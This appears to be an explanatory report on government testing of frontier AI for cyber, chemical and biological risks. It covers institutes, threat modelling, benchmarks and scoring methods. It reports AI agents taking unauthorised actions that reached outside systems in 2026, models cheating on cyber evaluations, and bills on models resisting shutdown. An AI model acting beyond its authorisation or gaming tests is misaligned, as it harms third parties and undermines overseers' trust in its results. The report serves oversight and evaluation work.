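# How governments test frontier AI for public safety risks and compare capabilities across countries

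## What government verification of AI risks means and how it began

Government verification of AI risks means a state finding out for itself what AI models can do and whether that threatens public safety. A government tester might check, for example, whether a model can break into a simulated company network or help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first public institutes for this work in November 2023. Both now test models from the largest AI companies, sometimes before release.

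Government verification is needed because the company that builds a model usually also tests it for danger, writes up the results and decides whether to release it. Fist, Depp and Withers (2023), in *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"*, told the White House that this is a conflict of interest. Writing from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, they recommended outside evaluators whose pay does not depend on the result. They also worried that when a company works toward a good score on a particular safety test, the score stops meaning much, even if the company did not intend to game the test. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026) contrasts AI oversight with car safety regulation. The American road safety regulator crash-tests cars itself, publishes the data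 and sets standards from it, while the AI industry has largely policed itself.

Even a perfectly honest AI company would have trouble judging whether a given hacking skill endangers a country, because that depends partly on information about the country's networks and enemies that its security agencies have and the company mostly lacks. Fist and colleagues therefore wanted agencies such as the National Security Agency to advise evaluators on which cyber capabilities would pose a serious risk.

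### The tasks of a verification regime

A verification regime is the set of rules, tests and bodies by which a government does this checking. It has six tasks, roughly in this order:

1. Name the harmful uses to guard against.
2. Build tests for the capabilities behind those uses.
3. Test the models, with enough access and effort to bring out what they can do.
4. Decide what follows from the results.
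5. Compare domestic models with foreign ones.
6. Renew the tests as models outgrow them.

If nobody identifies a harmful use at the start, nobody builds a test for it, and a clean result gives no evidence about that use.

The existing institutes take measurements and leave the fourth task largely to others. NIST's official page for the American testing centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists duties that include voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified tests for national security risks, and assessments of American and adversary systems. None of the listed duties lets the centre block or delay a release. Ilott and Leung, the UK institute's director and chief technology officer, wrote in their review *Our First Year* that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a model as safe. They described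 the results as evidence for governments deciding "if, when and how to intervene". They also said that the institute cannot publish all of its results because many contain sensitive material.

### The models and the tests

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Because it is general-purpose, the same model may write poetry, debug software and answer questions about virology, and its developer can't list in advance everything it will be good at.

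The quickest way to test such a model is with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Ilott and Leung described automated benchmarks that use hundreds of questions to give an initial assessment of a model. The UK institute also uses two slower methods. In red-teaming, specialists in a threat work through scenarios with the model. In human trials, novices or students attempt a potentially harmful task with AI while researchers measure whether it helps them. The institute combines all three methods because it has found no single test conclusive.

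*Safeguards* are the training and filters that make a model refuse or block harmful requests. They can hide a dangerous capability from ordinary users, so testers need to measure both what the model can do without its safeguards and how much work it takes to get past them.

How much protection safeguards give depends on how the developer releases the model. With a *closed* model, the developer keeps the parameters (the numbers produced by training, also called weights) on its own computers, and customers use the model through a website or a programming interface. The developer can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and cut off access. An *open-weight* model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Fist and colleagues pointed out that anyone who downloads such a model can train it a little further, at small cost compared with the original training, to remove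 its safeguards or add capabilities.

A government can't recall an open-weight model, so a worrying test result after release comes too late to restrict who can get the model. But it can download and test the model without the developer's help, which is valuable when the developer is in a rival country. NIST reports that its centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, in April 2026. Testing a closed model before release requires the developer's cooperation.

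### Verification between states

Diplomats use *verification* in a different sense. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines it as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. The typical case is an agreement between states, where each side wants to know whether the other is complying. This can involve checking how many AI chips the other side runs, where they are, how large a training run was, and whether developers carried out the safety tests they declared.

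The board concentrates on computing hardware because large data centres are hard to hide and one company, TSMC, makes roughly 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. Experts disagree widely about whether chips could have built-in checks that rival states would trust. Some of the estimates the board cites are that developing them would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others are that it is impossible.

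Testing a model is a smaller task than verifying an international agreement. A tester with good access to the model and a good set of tests can learn a lot about it without a treaty or data centre inspections. The two activities overlap because one state might want to check the capability test results that another reports for its models. But a country could run an excellent testing institute and still have no way of knowing whether a rival was breaking an agreement.

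### The 2023 proposal

Much of the thinking behind the present institutes appears in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper published the year they began. The paper sets out why the most capable models might need their own rules and what those rules could look like. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so the proposal came partly from inside the industry. Jade Leung, one of the lead authors, was then at OpenAI and later became chief technology officer of the UK institute.

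The paper defines a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. It says "could" because a rule covering only models already known to be dangerous would take effect too late for testing. As a first way to identify such models, the paper suggests the amount of computation used in training, and mentions 10^26 operations, perhaps more than any model had used at the time. It concedes that the definition is too imprecise for a statute. Fist and colleagues add that as training methods improve, developers need less computation to reach the same capability, so dangerous models fall below any fixed threshold.

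The argument rests on three problems: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is widely used, and capabilities spread quickly to others.

The first is the most contested, because it rests partly on the observation that particular skills sometimes jump suddenly as models grow, even while overall performance improves smoothly. Other researchers doubt that these jumps are real, as the authors acknowledge. But the argument holds even without them, because users kept finding ways to get more out of models after release, such as telling a model to reason step by step or connecting it to a search engine, and a test on release day can miss these gains.

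Anderljung and colleagues gave examples of how AI capabilities spread. Within a week of Meta's announcement of its LLaMA model in February 2023, users had posted the weights online, violating the terms of release. Google DeepMind had a model better than OpenAI's GPT-3 about seven months after GPT-3 was announced. Stanford researchers spent under $600 trying to recreate ChatGPT by training LLaMA on outputs from an OpenAI model, although later work found that this method does not match the larger model. Anderljung and colleagues say these cases are not necessarily typical, so they are evidence that fast copying happens but not of how fast it usually is.

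The proposal answers with three building blocks:

- *Safety standards.* Experts, companies, academics and consumer representatives would write them, and governments could later turn them into law. The authors' first set has four parts: assess risk before release, including tests for dangerous capabilities; let outside experts examine the model; match the terms of release to the assessed risk; and keep watching afterwards, repeating the assessment when something new turns up.
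- *Visibility for regulators.* Developers would register and report on their work. Audits and legal protection for whistleblowers would give regulators ways to check what the companies tell them.
- *Means of securing compliance.* These range from voluntary certification, through a supervisory authority that can name offenders and fine them, to a licence for releasing a frontier model and possibly for developing one. Drug approval is the model for the release licence. For the development licence the authors point to experimental aircraft, which need special certification in the United States before anyone may test them.

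They were cautious about licensing. They thought it was justified only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and weaker measures look inadequate, and that imposing it on the models of 2023 could be excessive. They also raised the obvious objections: rules written too early can lock in a poor understanding of the technology, compliance costs favour large incumbents, and a regulator without its own experts tends to depend on the companies it regulates. The last objection is a good argument for a testing institute, even for someone who opposes licensing, because an institute builds expertise before anyone has to write binding rules.

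### Which parts governments have adopted

Outside scrutiny, which is voluntary, has progressed the most. The UK institute evaluated 16 models in its first year and worked with companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The American centre examines unreleased models from those three companies and from Microsoft and xAI, according to the Financial Express in *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026).

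Standards also exist, mostly as promises and guidance. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. NIST, the standards agency that houses the American centre, works with industry on voluntary standards.

Reporting requirements have a more uneven history. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked Biden's AI policy in January 2025, and the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls that policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry". According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, developers must still document and report what their systems can do in other jurisdictions, including the European Union and China.

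Compliance is the least developed of the three blocks. Neither the UK nor the US requires a licence to release a frontier model. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), deals with models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. In September 2026, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. ABC News reported in November that his administration had not said how it would monitor them.

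### The testing institutes, 2023 to 2026

The institutes have changed names often enough that the same body can look like three different ones.

- November 2023: The UK hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and launches its AI Safety Institute. The United States announces an institute of the same name, though FedScoop, in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, dates its actual establishment to 2024.
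- April 2024: The two institutes sign an agreement to work together, and go on to run several joint tests.
- November 2024: A network of ten such institutes prepares to meet for the first time.
- 14 February 2025: The UK body becomes the AI Security Institute.
- June 2025: The American body becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026), reporting in late May 2026, puts the change "almost a year" earlier.
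- Autumn 2026: CAISI becomes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, reported Trump's wish for the new term on 22 September. An executive order then told agencies to use it, as ExecutiveGov notes in *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The centre's new name was in the press by 12 October, and the NSA (2026) used it in an official release that month.

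The American centre's name changes seem to reflect politics more than any change in what it tests for. When the Commerce Department launched CAISI, it complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security", as quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. Yet the centre's official page still puts cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons first in its testing. The UK institute tested for the same dangers in its first year, and also examined models acting autonomously, the strength of safeguards and effects on society. The clearer shift is toward rivalry between countries. By March 2026, NIST (2026) listed tracking "strategic competition between the U.S. and China on AI" among the centre's focus areas.

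### The incidents of 2026

Pressure for testing grew in the second half of 2026, after AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) entered the systems of real organisations without permission. Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or evaluation, and about half reached an outside party, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. The article is an opinion piece by an executive of a security company, which has an interest in the subject, but the count is based on the developers' own disclosures. Some of the harm came from testing itself. In Anthropic's cases, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left the test machines connected to the live internet, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation.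 In October, CAISSI and two American security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling such incidents, including confirming containment before agents resume work and notifying the government.

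## Deciding which harmful uses to test for

An institute can test a model in depth for only a few dangers, so someone must choose which. The usual method is *threat modelling*, which means describing who would cause a harm, by what steps, and which of those steps AI would make easier. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the EU's guidance for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, calls this "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

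Test scores mean little without a threat model. If a model solves 60 percent of a set of hacking exercises, how worrying that is depends on which real attacks need those skills and who lacks them today. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which Britain's AI Security Institute published under an earlier name, says that the institute could not translate test results into assessments of risk without detailed risk modelling. It adds that this work often needs highly sensitive information about attackers, which is a good reason for governments to do some of it themselves.

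### From a harm to something measurable

In the example below, a criminal gang shuts down a hospital's computer network and demands a ransom. The gang and the facts about it are invented, but the analysis follows the steps of a real threat model.

The modeller starts by specifying the actor and the harm. "Hackers" is too vague, because a teenager and an intelligence service lack different things, so AI would help them differently. The *Code of Practice for GPAI*, by contrast, defines one type of attacker as roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation and have no existing access to the target. Say the hospital gang is weaker, with six members, two of them skilled, and a few weeks to spend on each victim. The harm needs to be just as specific, because a hospital that turns away emergency patients for a week has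 suffered much more than one that loses its email for an afternoon.

The next task is to list the steps in the attack. Broadly, the gang has to get into the network, learn its layout, reach and disable the systems the hospital can't work without, and collect the money.

The modeller then asks what stops the gang from doing this more often. Perhaps getting in is easy, but finding a way through an unfamiliar network takes one of the two skilled members several days. In that case the gang is short of skill, which keeps it away from well-defended hospitals, and of labour, which limits how many it can attack at once. An AI model could ease the skill shortage by advising the four unskilled members, and the labour shortage by doing the work itself. The AI Security Institute wants its tests to cover both kinds of help.

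Whether AI removes the block depends on what the gang could do without AI, and developers use different baselines to measure this. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that tests AI models, collects the safety policies of twelve companies. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares its model with the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind compares its model with a world without generative AI, and Meta asks what a model would "uniquely enable".

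The result can depend on which baseline testers use. If they compare each model only with last year's, each may add too little to cause alarm, even when the total gain over five years is large. A fixed baseline such as 2021 avoids this problem, but the measured gain then includes help that the gang can already get from an older model that anyone can download. Restricting the new model wouldn't take that help away.

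The modeller also has to check the remaining steps. If the hospital can restore everything from backups within a day, a gang that moves through the network twice as fast may still not get paid. The model's abilities are the same whether or not the hospital can recover quickly, so testing the model alone can't show how much risk it creates.

Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and other scientists met in London in April 2026 and signed a joint statement on AI-driven attacks. They warned that on current trends non-state groups with limited technical ability could acquire some state-level means of cyberattack within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Testers can use a threat model to turn this forecast into something they can check.

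The last step is to write down the capability. For the hospital gang, it might be that a model starting from an ordinary staff account on a simulated network of realistic size can reach a protected system without human help and within a fixed amount of computation. Google DeepMind similarly looks for the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then defines its thresholds as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow those paths.

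Which capability to measure depends on who might misuse the model. For example, the version of Anthropic's policy that METR quotes sets one threshold for significantly helping people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use weapons of mass destruction, and a higher one for substantially helping a moderately resourced state programme.

Testers usually measure a stand-in for the dangerous capability, since nobody can safely test whether a model causes a mass-casualty attack. The AI Security Institute therefore wants subject experts to confirm that each stand-in is fair, and it aims to decide in advance which results would count as crossing a threshold. It also warns against reading too much into one low score, because it found that the same model's performance can vary greatly between areas of hacking.

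### Criteria for choosing

Threat modelling identifies more potential harmful uses than any institute can test for. Institutes can narrow the list by considering how severe the harm would be, how much AI adds to existing means of causing it, whether anyone can measure the capability, and whether a government could act on the result.

Besides the number of victims, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* gives weight to whether a harm would unfold too fast for anyone to respond, set off further harms, be irreversible, or let a few people do disproportionate damage. By these standards, a ransom attack on one hospital is a serious crime, but the same attack on two hundred hospitals in one night could be a national emergency. So in the example, a government may worry more about AI making up for the gang's shortage of labour than for its shortage of skill.

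Even the gravest harms can be a lower priority for testing if AI adds little to the risk. A terrorist group that wants a nuclear bomb mainly lacks enriched material, which a chatbot can't supply. Pathogens are more worrying because lack of know-how is a larger part of what holds a novice back.

Testers can reasonably ask that a harm be measurable, but insisting on clean numbers will steer them toward hacking and away from manipulation, regardless of which is worse. An attack on a simulated network either succeeds or fails, while AI's effect on an election is spread over millions of people and hard to separate from other causes. Companies disagree about how much to rely on numbers. METR found that xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, whereas Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible while the science is young.

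A government can do more with a test result than restrict the model. Executive Order 14409, as printed in the Federal Register, directs the American cybersecurity agency CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. If a test showed that a new model could do the gang's work, CISA would know which defences to strengthen first. Job losses don't meet this criterion well, even if they turn out to be severe, because no test of a model shows how many employers will replace people with it. Surveys are better suited to measuring that, and a draft House bill would have the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics add questions about AI to theirs, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

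The AI Security Institute chose its areas in a similar way. It considered where the potential harm was greatest, where a government has special expertise, such as in national security, and what work others were not already doing.

### What the official lists cover

Governments applying these criteria have drawn up very different lists. Executive Order 14409 sets up a classified process for testing only "advanced cyber capabilities". Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill, the American AI Security Act, on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk reports that it would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review models for serious cyber threats and for help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* gives the same list, and neither report mentions nuclear weapons.

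TC260, China's main committee for cybersecurity standards, released version 2.0 of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, found warnings in it about losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, as well as concerns about employment, independent learning and emotional dependence on AI. *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a summary by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, lists cyberattacks, "cognitive warfare" and loss of control, but does not say which version it covers. Even if it covers the 2024 version, those items are probably in version 2.0 too, since SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes the update as keeping the overall structure and adding detail.

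| Instrument | Cyberattacks | Weapons | Loss of human control | Manipulation and other harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (US, June 2026) | Yes | No | No | No |
| American AI Security Act (US bill, November 2026) | Yes | Chemical, biological, radiological | No | No |
| *Code of Practice for GPAI* (EU, July 2025) | Yes | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Yes | Manipulation; developers must also look for other risks |
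| AI Security Institute (UK, before February 2025) | Yes | Chemical, biological | Yes, through tests of autonomous agents | Manipulation, unsafe advice, criminal misuse, social destabilisation |
| AI Safety Governance Framework (China, 2024 and 2025) | Yes | Nuclear, biological, chemical, missile | Yes | Cognitive warfare, discrimination, employment, learning, emotional dependence |

Cyberattacks are the only danger on all five lists. This may be as much because they are convenient to test for as because they are severe. Tests for them are unusually easy to score, and governments have agencies that know the subject well.

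The lists vary in length partly because they serve different purposes. The American order needs one threshold that the NSA can apply, while the Chinese framework covers the whole life of an AI system, including defects in its training data, and many of its items were not meant as tests of a finished model. The American order also leaves out some of what American testers do, such as the work on biological and chemical weapons at NIST's testing centre.

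Members of Congress disagree about which AI risks to address. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee in June 2026 includes nuclear weapons. An incident-reporting bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran extends to models that resist shutdown or speed up the development of more powerful AI, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) includes civil liberties and labour markets in its opening list of concerns.

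Developers agree with one another more than the governments do. In the table METR compiled in December 2025, all twelve companies except Cohere cover biological or chemical weapons in some form. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA include manipulation, one of the four risks the EU tells every developer of the most capable models to assess.

### Whether a short list leaves out too much

At an event in November 2026, Gottheimer argued for starting small. "We're not going to be able to boil the ocean on day one," he said, as MeriTalk reported. He was talking about legislation, but the point applies at least as well to testing. Each harm needs its own threat model, specialists and scoring method, and the AI Security Institute found human trials too slow to run for every danger. An institute that claims to test for thirty harms but tests for most of them badly will eventually report nothing alarming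 about a model that later does damage. Companies and ministers would then have reason to doubt its good tests too.

The objection is that testing can miss a danger that isn't on the list. Under Executive Order 14409, a model that could guide a novice to a dangerous pathogen but was poor at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model, the order's term for a model above its cyber threshold. Rep. Josh Gottheimer named novel bioweapons alongside cyber risks in his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), released the day Trump signed the order.

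His own bill also has a gap. Its list covers what people might do with a model, but the incidents of 2026 involved agents taking actions that nobody had authorised. He has a separate bill on that subject. The Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) presents it as a way for businesses and federal agencies to find and stop agents inside their own networks, which is different from testing a model for such behaviour before release.

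One instrument can cover a short list of harmful uses as long as some other body tests for the rest. For this to work, somebody has to keep track of which uses the list leaves out.

The EU has tried a compromise in which developers must always assess four specified risks and must also look for others, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The weakness is that developers search for these other risks themselves and have little to gain from finding any.

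Government testers could do some of the searching for unlisted harms themselves. In one of the AI Security Institute's methods, a specialist gives the model a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and explores how far it gets, which can reveal harms that nobody thought to list. The institute also widened its list during its first year, when its societal impacts team took on criminal misuse and social destabilisation. A short list is much easier to defend when testers set aside time for this kind of search and can add what they find.

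### Whether to regulate uses or models

Threat models describe harmful uses, but the tests based on them measure what a general-purpose model can do. Lawmakers disagree about whether the law should address harmful uses or model capabilities.

Supporters of regulating uses rather than capabilities argue that people do the harm, and that most of what they do is already a crime. The capabilities are often valuable. A model that finds weaknesses in a hospital's software is as useful to the hospital as to an attacker, and Executive Order 14409 sets up a clearinghouse to find and fix such weaknesses with the AI industry's help. Supporters also argue that rules on capabilities would burden every developer and honest user to hinder a few criminals.

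Supporters of rules on models answer that criminal law mostly acts after the damage, and only against people the police can reach. That may be tolerable for fraud, but it is not much help against a ransomware gang in a country that won't extradite, or against an engineered epidemic. A developer is a single known company that can add safeguards before anyone misuses the model, though it largely loses that chance once it releases the weights for download.

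Laws about use are also hard to apply to the agents that acted without authorisation in 2026. The order tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who "utilizes AI" to break into computers. It is unclear who that would be when a developer's own agent enters an outside system during a test without being told to.

Advocates of use-based rules can reply that a model's capabilities are a poor guide to actual harm. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* partly acknowledges this by listing sources of risk that a test of the model alone cannot measure, including the number of users, the tools the model can access, and the balance between attackers and defenders.

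In practice, governments mix the two. Executive Order 14409 has one section on measuring capabilities and another on prosecuting criminals. China's 2024 framework covered both risks inherent in the technology and, separately, risks in its application (DLA Piper, *China releases AI Safety Governance Framework*, 2024).

The draft Great American AI Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would override state laws on AI models for three years but leave state laws on AI use and deployment in place, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). Developers would publish plans for preventing catastrophes and submit to outside audits under federal oversight. The draft would also double the fines for several kinds of fraud when the offender uses AI.

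Regulating a model's use will be hard to separate from regulating the model. According to FedScoop, the draft would let states regulate models after deployment. If a state required every chatbot available to its residents to refuse certain requests, a developer might have to retrain its model to comply. The developer could then argue in court that the state was regulating the model itself.

A more workable approach is to sort harmful uses by how severe the harm is and whether it can be reversed. Laws on how people use AI will often be enough when victims can recover and the police can find the culprit, as with most fraud. But if the harm would be sudden, very large or permanent, a government needs to know what a model can do before criminals have it.

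## Building question sets and simulated attacks

A threat model might end with a capability such as "the model can get from an ordinary staff account to a protected system without human help". To test for it, evaluators have to decide which network to use, how many attempts to allow and what counts as success. Most automated tests are question sets or simulated attacks. In a question set, software asks a model hundreds of questions and grades the answers. In a simulated attack, the model gets hacking tools and a practice network, and software records how far it gets.

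NIST's testing centre, then called CAISI, released draft advice on automated tests, numbered AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as voluntary guidance, mainly for the technical staff who run evaluations. In July the international network of testing institutes, NAAIMES (2026), published a guide to automated evaluations that links to the January text and not to a final one, so AI 800-2 still seems to be a draft. In August NIST (2026) asked for comments on another draft about evaluation, AI 200-2.

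### From a capability to a score

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) goes through the practices in AI 800-2 in order, from setting an objective to reporting the result. The first is to state what the test should find out. A tester could use the same chemistry questions to learn whether a model knows how to make a toxic compound, or whether it would tell a stranger. Safeguards have to be off for the first aim, because the tester may otherwise mistake a refusal for ignorance, and on for the second.

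Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to grade, but the AI Security Institute finds that open-ended ones give a much fuller picture of what a model can do. To test hacking, the institute relies heavily on "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find a flag hidden on a target computer. Software can grade these without judgement because the model either finds the flag or doesn't.

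Writing the questions is slow because each one needs an answer that experts agree on and that the model hasn't already read. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* describes a good way to find such answers, although its test covers drug design rather than dangerous chemistry. In most of the 99 problems, the model is given what researchers knew partway through a real project. In one, it must then predict how strongly three related compounds will block a protein studied in cancer research and how quickly liver enzymes will break them down. The grader compares the predictions with the researchers' later measurements and gives partial credit for close answers. Even so, OpenAI can't rule out that its models had seen the published studies, according to Infobae's *OpenAI creó una prueba para medir si la IA puede razonar* (2026).

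Questions also need to be hard enough to test new models. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks in existing biology benchmarks no longer provide any information about new models, whose recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks. Few people can write hard questions about chemical and biological weapons, and CAISI has hired some of them. In October 2025 the contractor Signature Science (2025) announced that CAISI had selected it to develop benchmarks under an agreement worth up to $3 million.

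Hand-grading open-ended answers takes too long when there are hundreds of questions and dozens of models. The AI Security Institute uses a second language model to grade the answers, following a rubric in which experts specify what a correct answer must contain. It calibrates this grader against scores from human experts.

Testers also have to choose settings, such as the wording of the prompt and how much computing the model can use. The draft calls for results that are comparable, realistic and affordable, and that show the model at its best, but these aims conflict. In one set of short hacking tasks, the AI Security Institute (AISI) limits every model to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that this limit makes results comparable over time but understates what the newest models can do. In its larger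 simulations, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens.

The tester then estimates how far the score might be off. The score could have been different because a model's answers vary between attempts, or because the test writers could have chosen different questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a companion NIST publication, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A government asking whether a model understands nerve agents wants to know its accuracy on the wider population.

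Their method treats each answer as the product of the model's ability and the question's difficulty. In a simple version,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a - d$$

where *p* is the chance of a correct answer, *a* is the model's ability and *d* is the difficulty of the question. Once statisticians know how much *d* varies between questions, they can estimate how much the score would move with a fresh set. NIST tried the approach on 22 models and three common benchmarks, and reports that in many cases it measures the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do. Jamison (2026), in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, adds the condition that the statistical model must be correctly specified.

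For the last stage, reporting, the draft asks evaluators to consider publishing results for each question as well as averages, and to qualify their claims. AISI qualifies its claims well when explaining one of its scores. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time at hacking tasks that take experts 16 minutes, with 2.5 million tokens per task, provided the tasks are similar to those in AISI's set.

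The draft also encourages evaluators to release transcripts, the full records of what a model did during a test. A transcript can reveal cheating, where a model reaches the answer by a route the test wasn't meant to measure, such as looking up a published solution. Because of this, a success rate deserves little trust until someone has checked the transcripts. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* points to an earlier write-up of the same problem.

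### The objection that averages hide unreliable behaviour

Researchers at Princeton University support the draft but think it pays too little attention to reliability. They studied 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, repeating each task five times. A model often got different results on the same task under identical conditions. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning sometimes made a model fail. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only marginally. The researchers call these findings preliminary because they come from a limited set of benchmarks.

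Suppose two models each score 50 percent on 100 tasks. Model A always solves the same 50 tasks and fails the rest, while Model B has an even chance on every task. If each model gets five attempts at every task, Model A still solves 50, but Model B solves about 97 at least once, because its chance of failing a task five times in a row is 1 in 32.

A company that wants to automate customer service would prefer Model A, because the company can learn which tasks not to give it. But Model B is more worrying if an attacker can keep trying. The Princeton researchers focus mainly on people who need the AI agents they deploy to work every time. A government testing for misuse can use the same repeated runs, but should also report how often a model succeeds at least once in several attempts. That figure matters less where a failed attempt would expose the attacker.

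Averages can also combine very different skills. On OpenAI's drug-design test, GPT-6 Astra earned 83.3 percent of the credit overall. According to Infobae, it earned 95.4 percent for reconstructing molecules but only about half for choosing compounds and predicting numerical properties. If a harmful project depended on choosing the right compound, the overall score would overstate the danger the model poses.

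The Princeton researchers also found that mistakes in an answer key distort measures of reliability more than measures of accuracy. In τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service, some models solved a task confidently but looked overconfident because an error in the key meant their solution was marked wrong. After the researchers removed tasks with known errors, almost every model looked better at predicting its own success.

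### Question sets in chemistry

WMDP-Chem, the chemistry part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, is a public multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25 percent. The models compared in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) scored between 58.6 and 78.2 percent. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives a human expert score of 43.3 percent.

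These scores include lucky guesses. If test-takers either know an answer or guess at random, the share they know is (score − 25) / 75, or about 24 percent for the experts, 45 percent for the weakest model and 71 percent for the strongest.

Even after this correction, models answer more questions correctly than the experts do, but that doesn't make them better at producing chemical weapons. A chemist can look up a forgotten fact, handle the materials and notice when a reaction is going wrong, and the questions test none of these abilities. *SciHazard* (2026) similarly criticizes existing question sets in general for testing factual recall rather than scenarios in which someone could act on the answer.

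*Beam Model Technical Report* scores multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A to D and taking the most probable letter as its answer, rather than having the model write one. This can detect knowledge that the model would refuse to share in conversation, so it doesn't test whether safeguards work.

DualChem, a benchmark that Scale AI released in October 2026, tests both a model's knowledge of chemistry and its willingness to share it. Scale, which builds evaluation tools for companies and governments, developed it with NIST's centre, by then called CAISSI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the government chose chemistry as the subject. Experts selected 600 questions on topics including molecular design and synthesis, and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them. The questions are dual-use,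 meaning the same answer could serve a good or a bad purpose. A question might be about how to synthesise a protein by a process that works for both useful and harmful materials.

Scale tested about 30 models. They typically answered about 50 percent of the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67 percent. If the 600 questions are a fair sample of their kind, the choice of questions adds an error of only about four percentage points either way, so the best models really are ahead of the typical one. The implications of a 50 percent score for public safety are much less clear, because Scale wanted to learn how much a novice gains from a model, and that requires knowing how novices do without one.

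Scale also found significant differences in how models and experts rated the severity of the questions. Even when models recognised a question as potentially dual-use, they usually answered it. Madhu Sehwag, the research lead, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but she told FedScoop that "we actually don't see this dependency."

A model can be right to answer a flagged question. Students and drug researchers often ask dual-use questions, and a model that refused them all would be useless for chemistry. But it is worrying that the models' refusals didn't match how risky the questions were, which suggests that their ability to recognise a dangerous question did little to control what they shared.

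*CyberDualEval* (2026) similarly found that the models it tested weren't sensitive enough to the difference between low-risk and high-risk hacking requests. It turns 430 tasks built from software vulnerabilities into 1,290 by splitting each into three phases: analysing the flaw, proving that an attacker could use it, and writing a working exploit. It scores each response by how much it reduces the effort still needed for an unauthorised attack.

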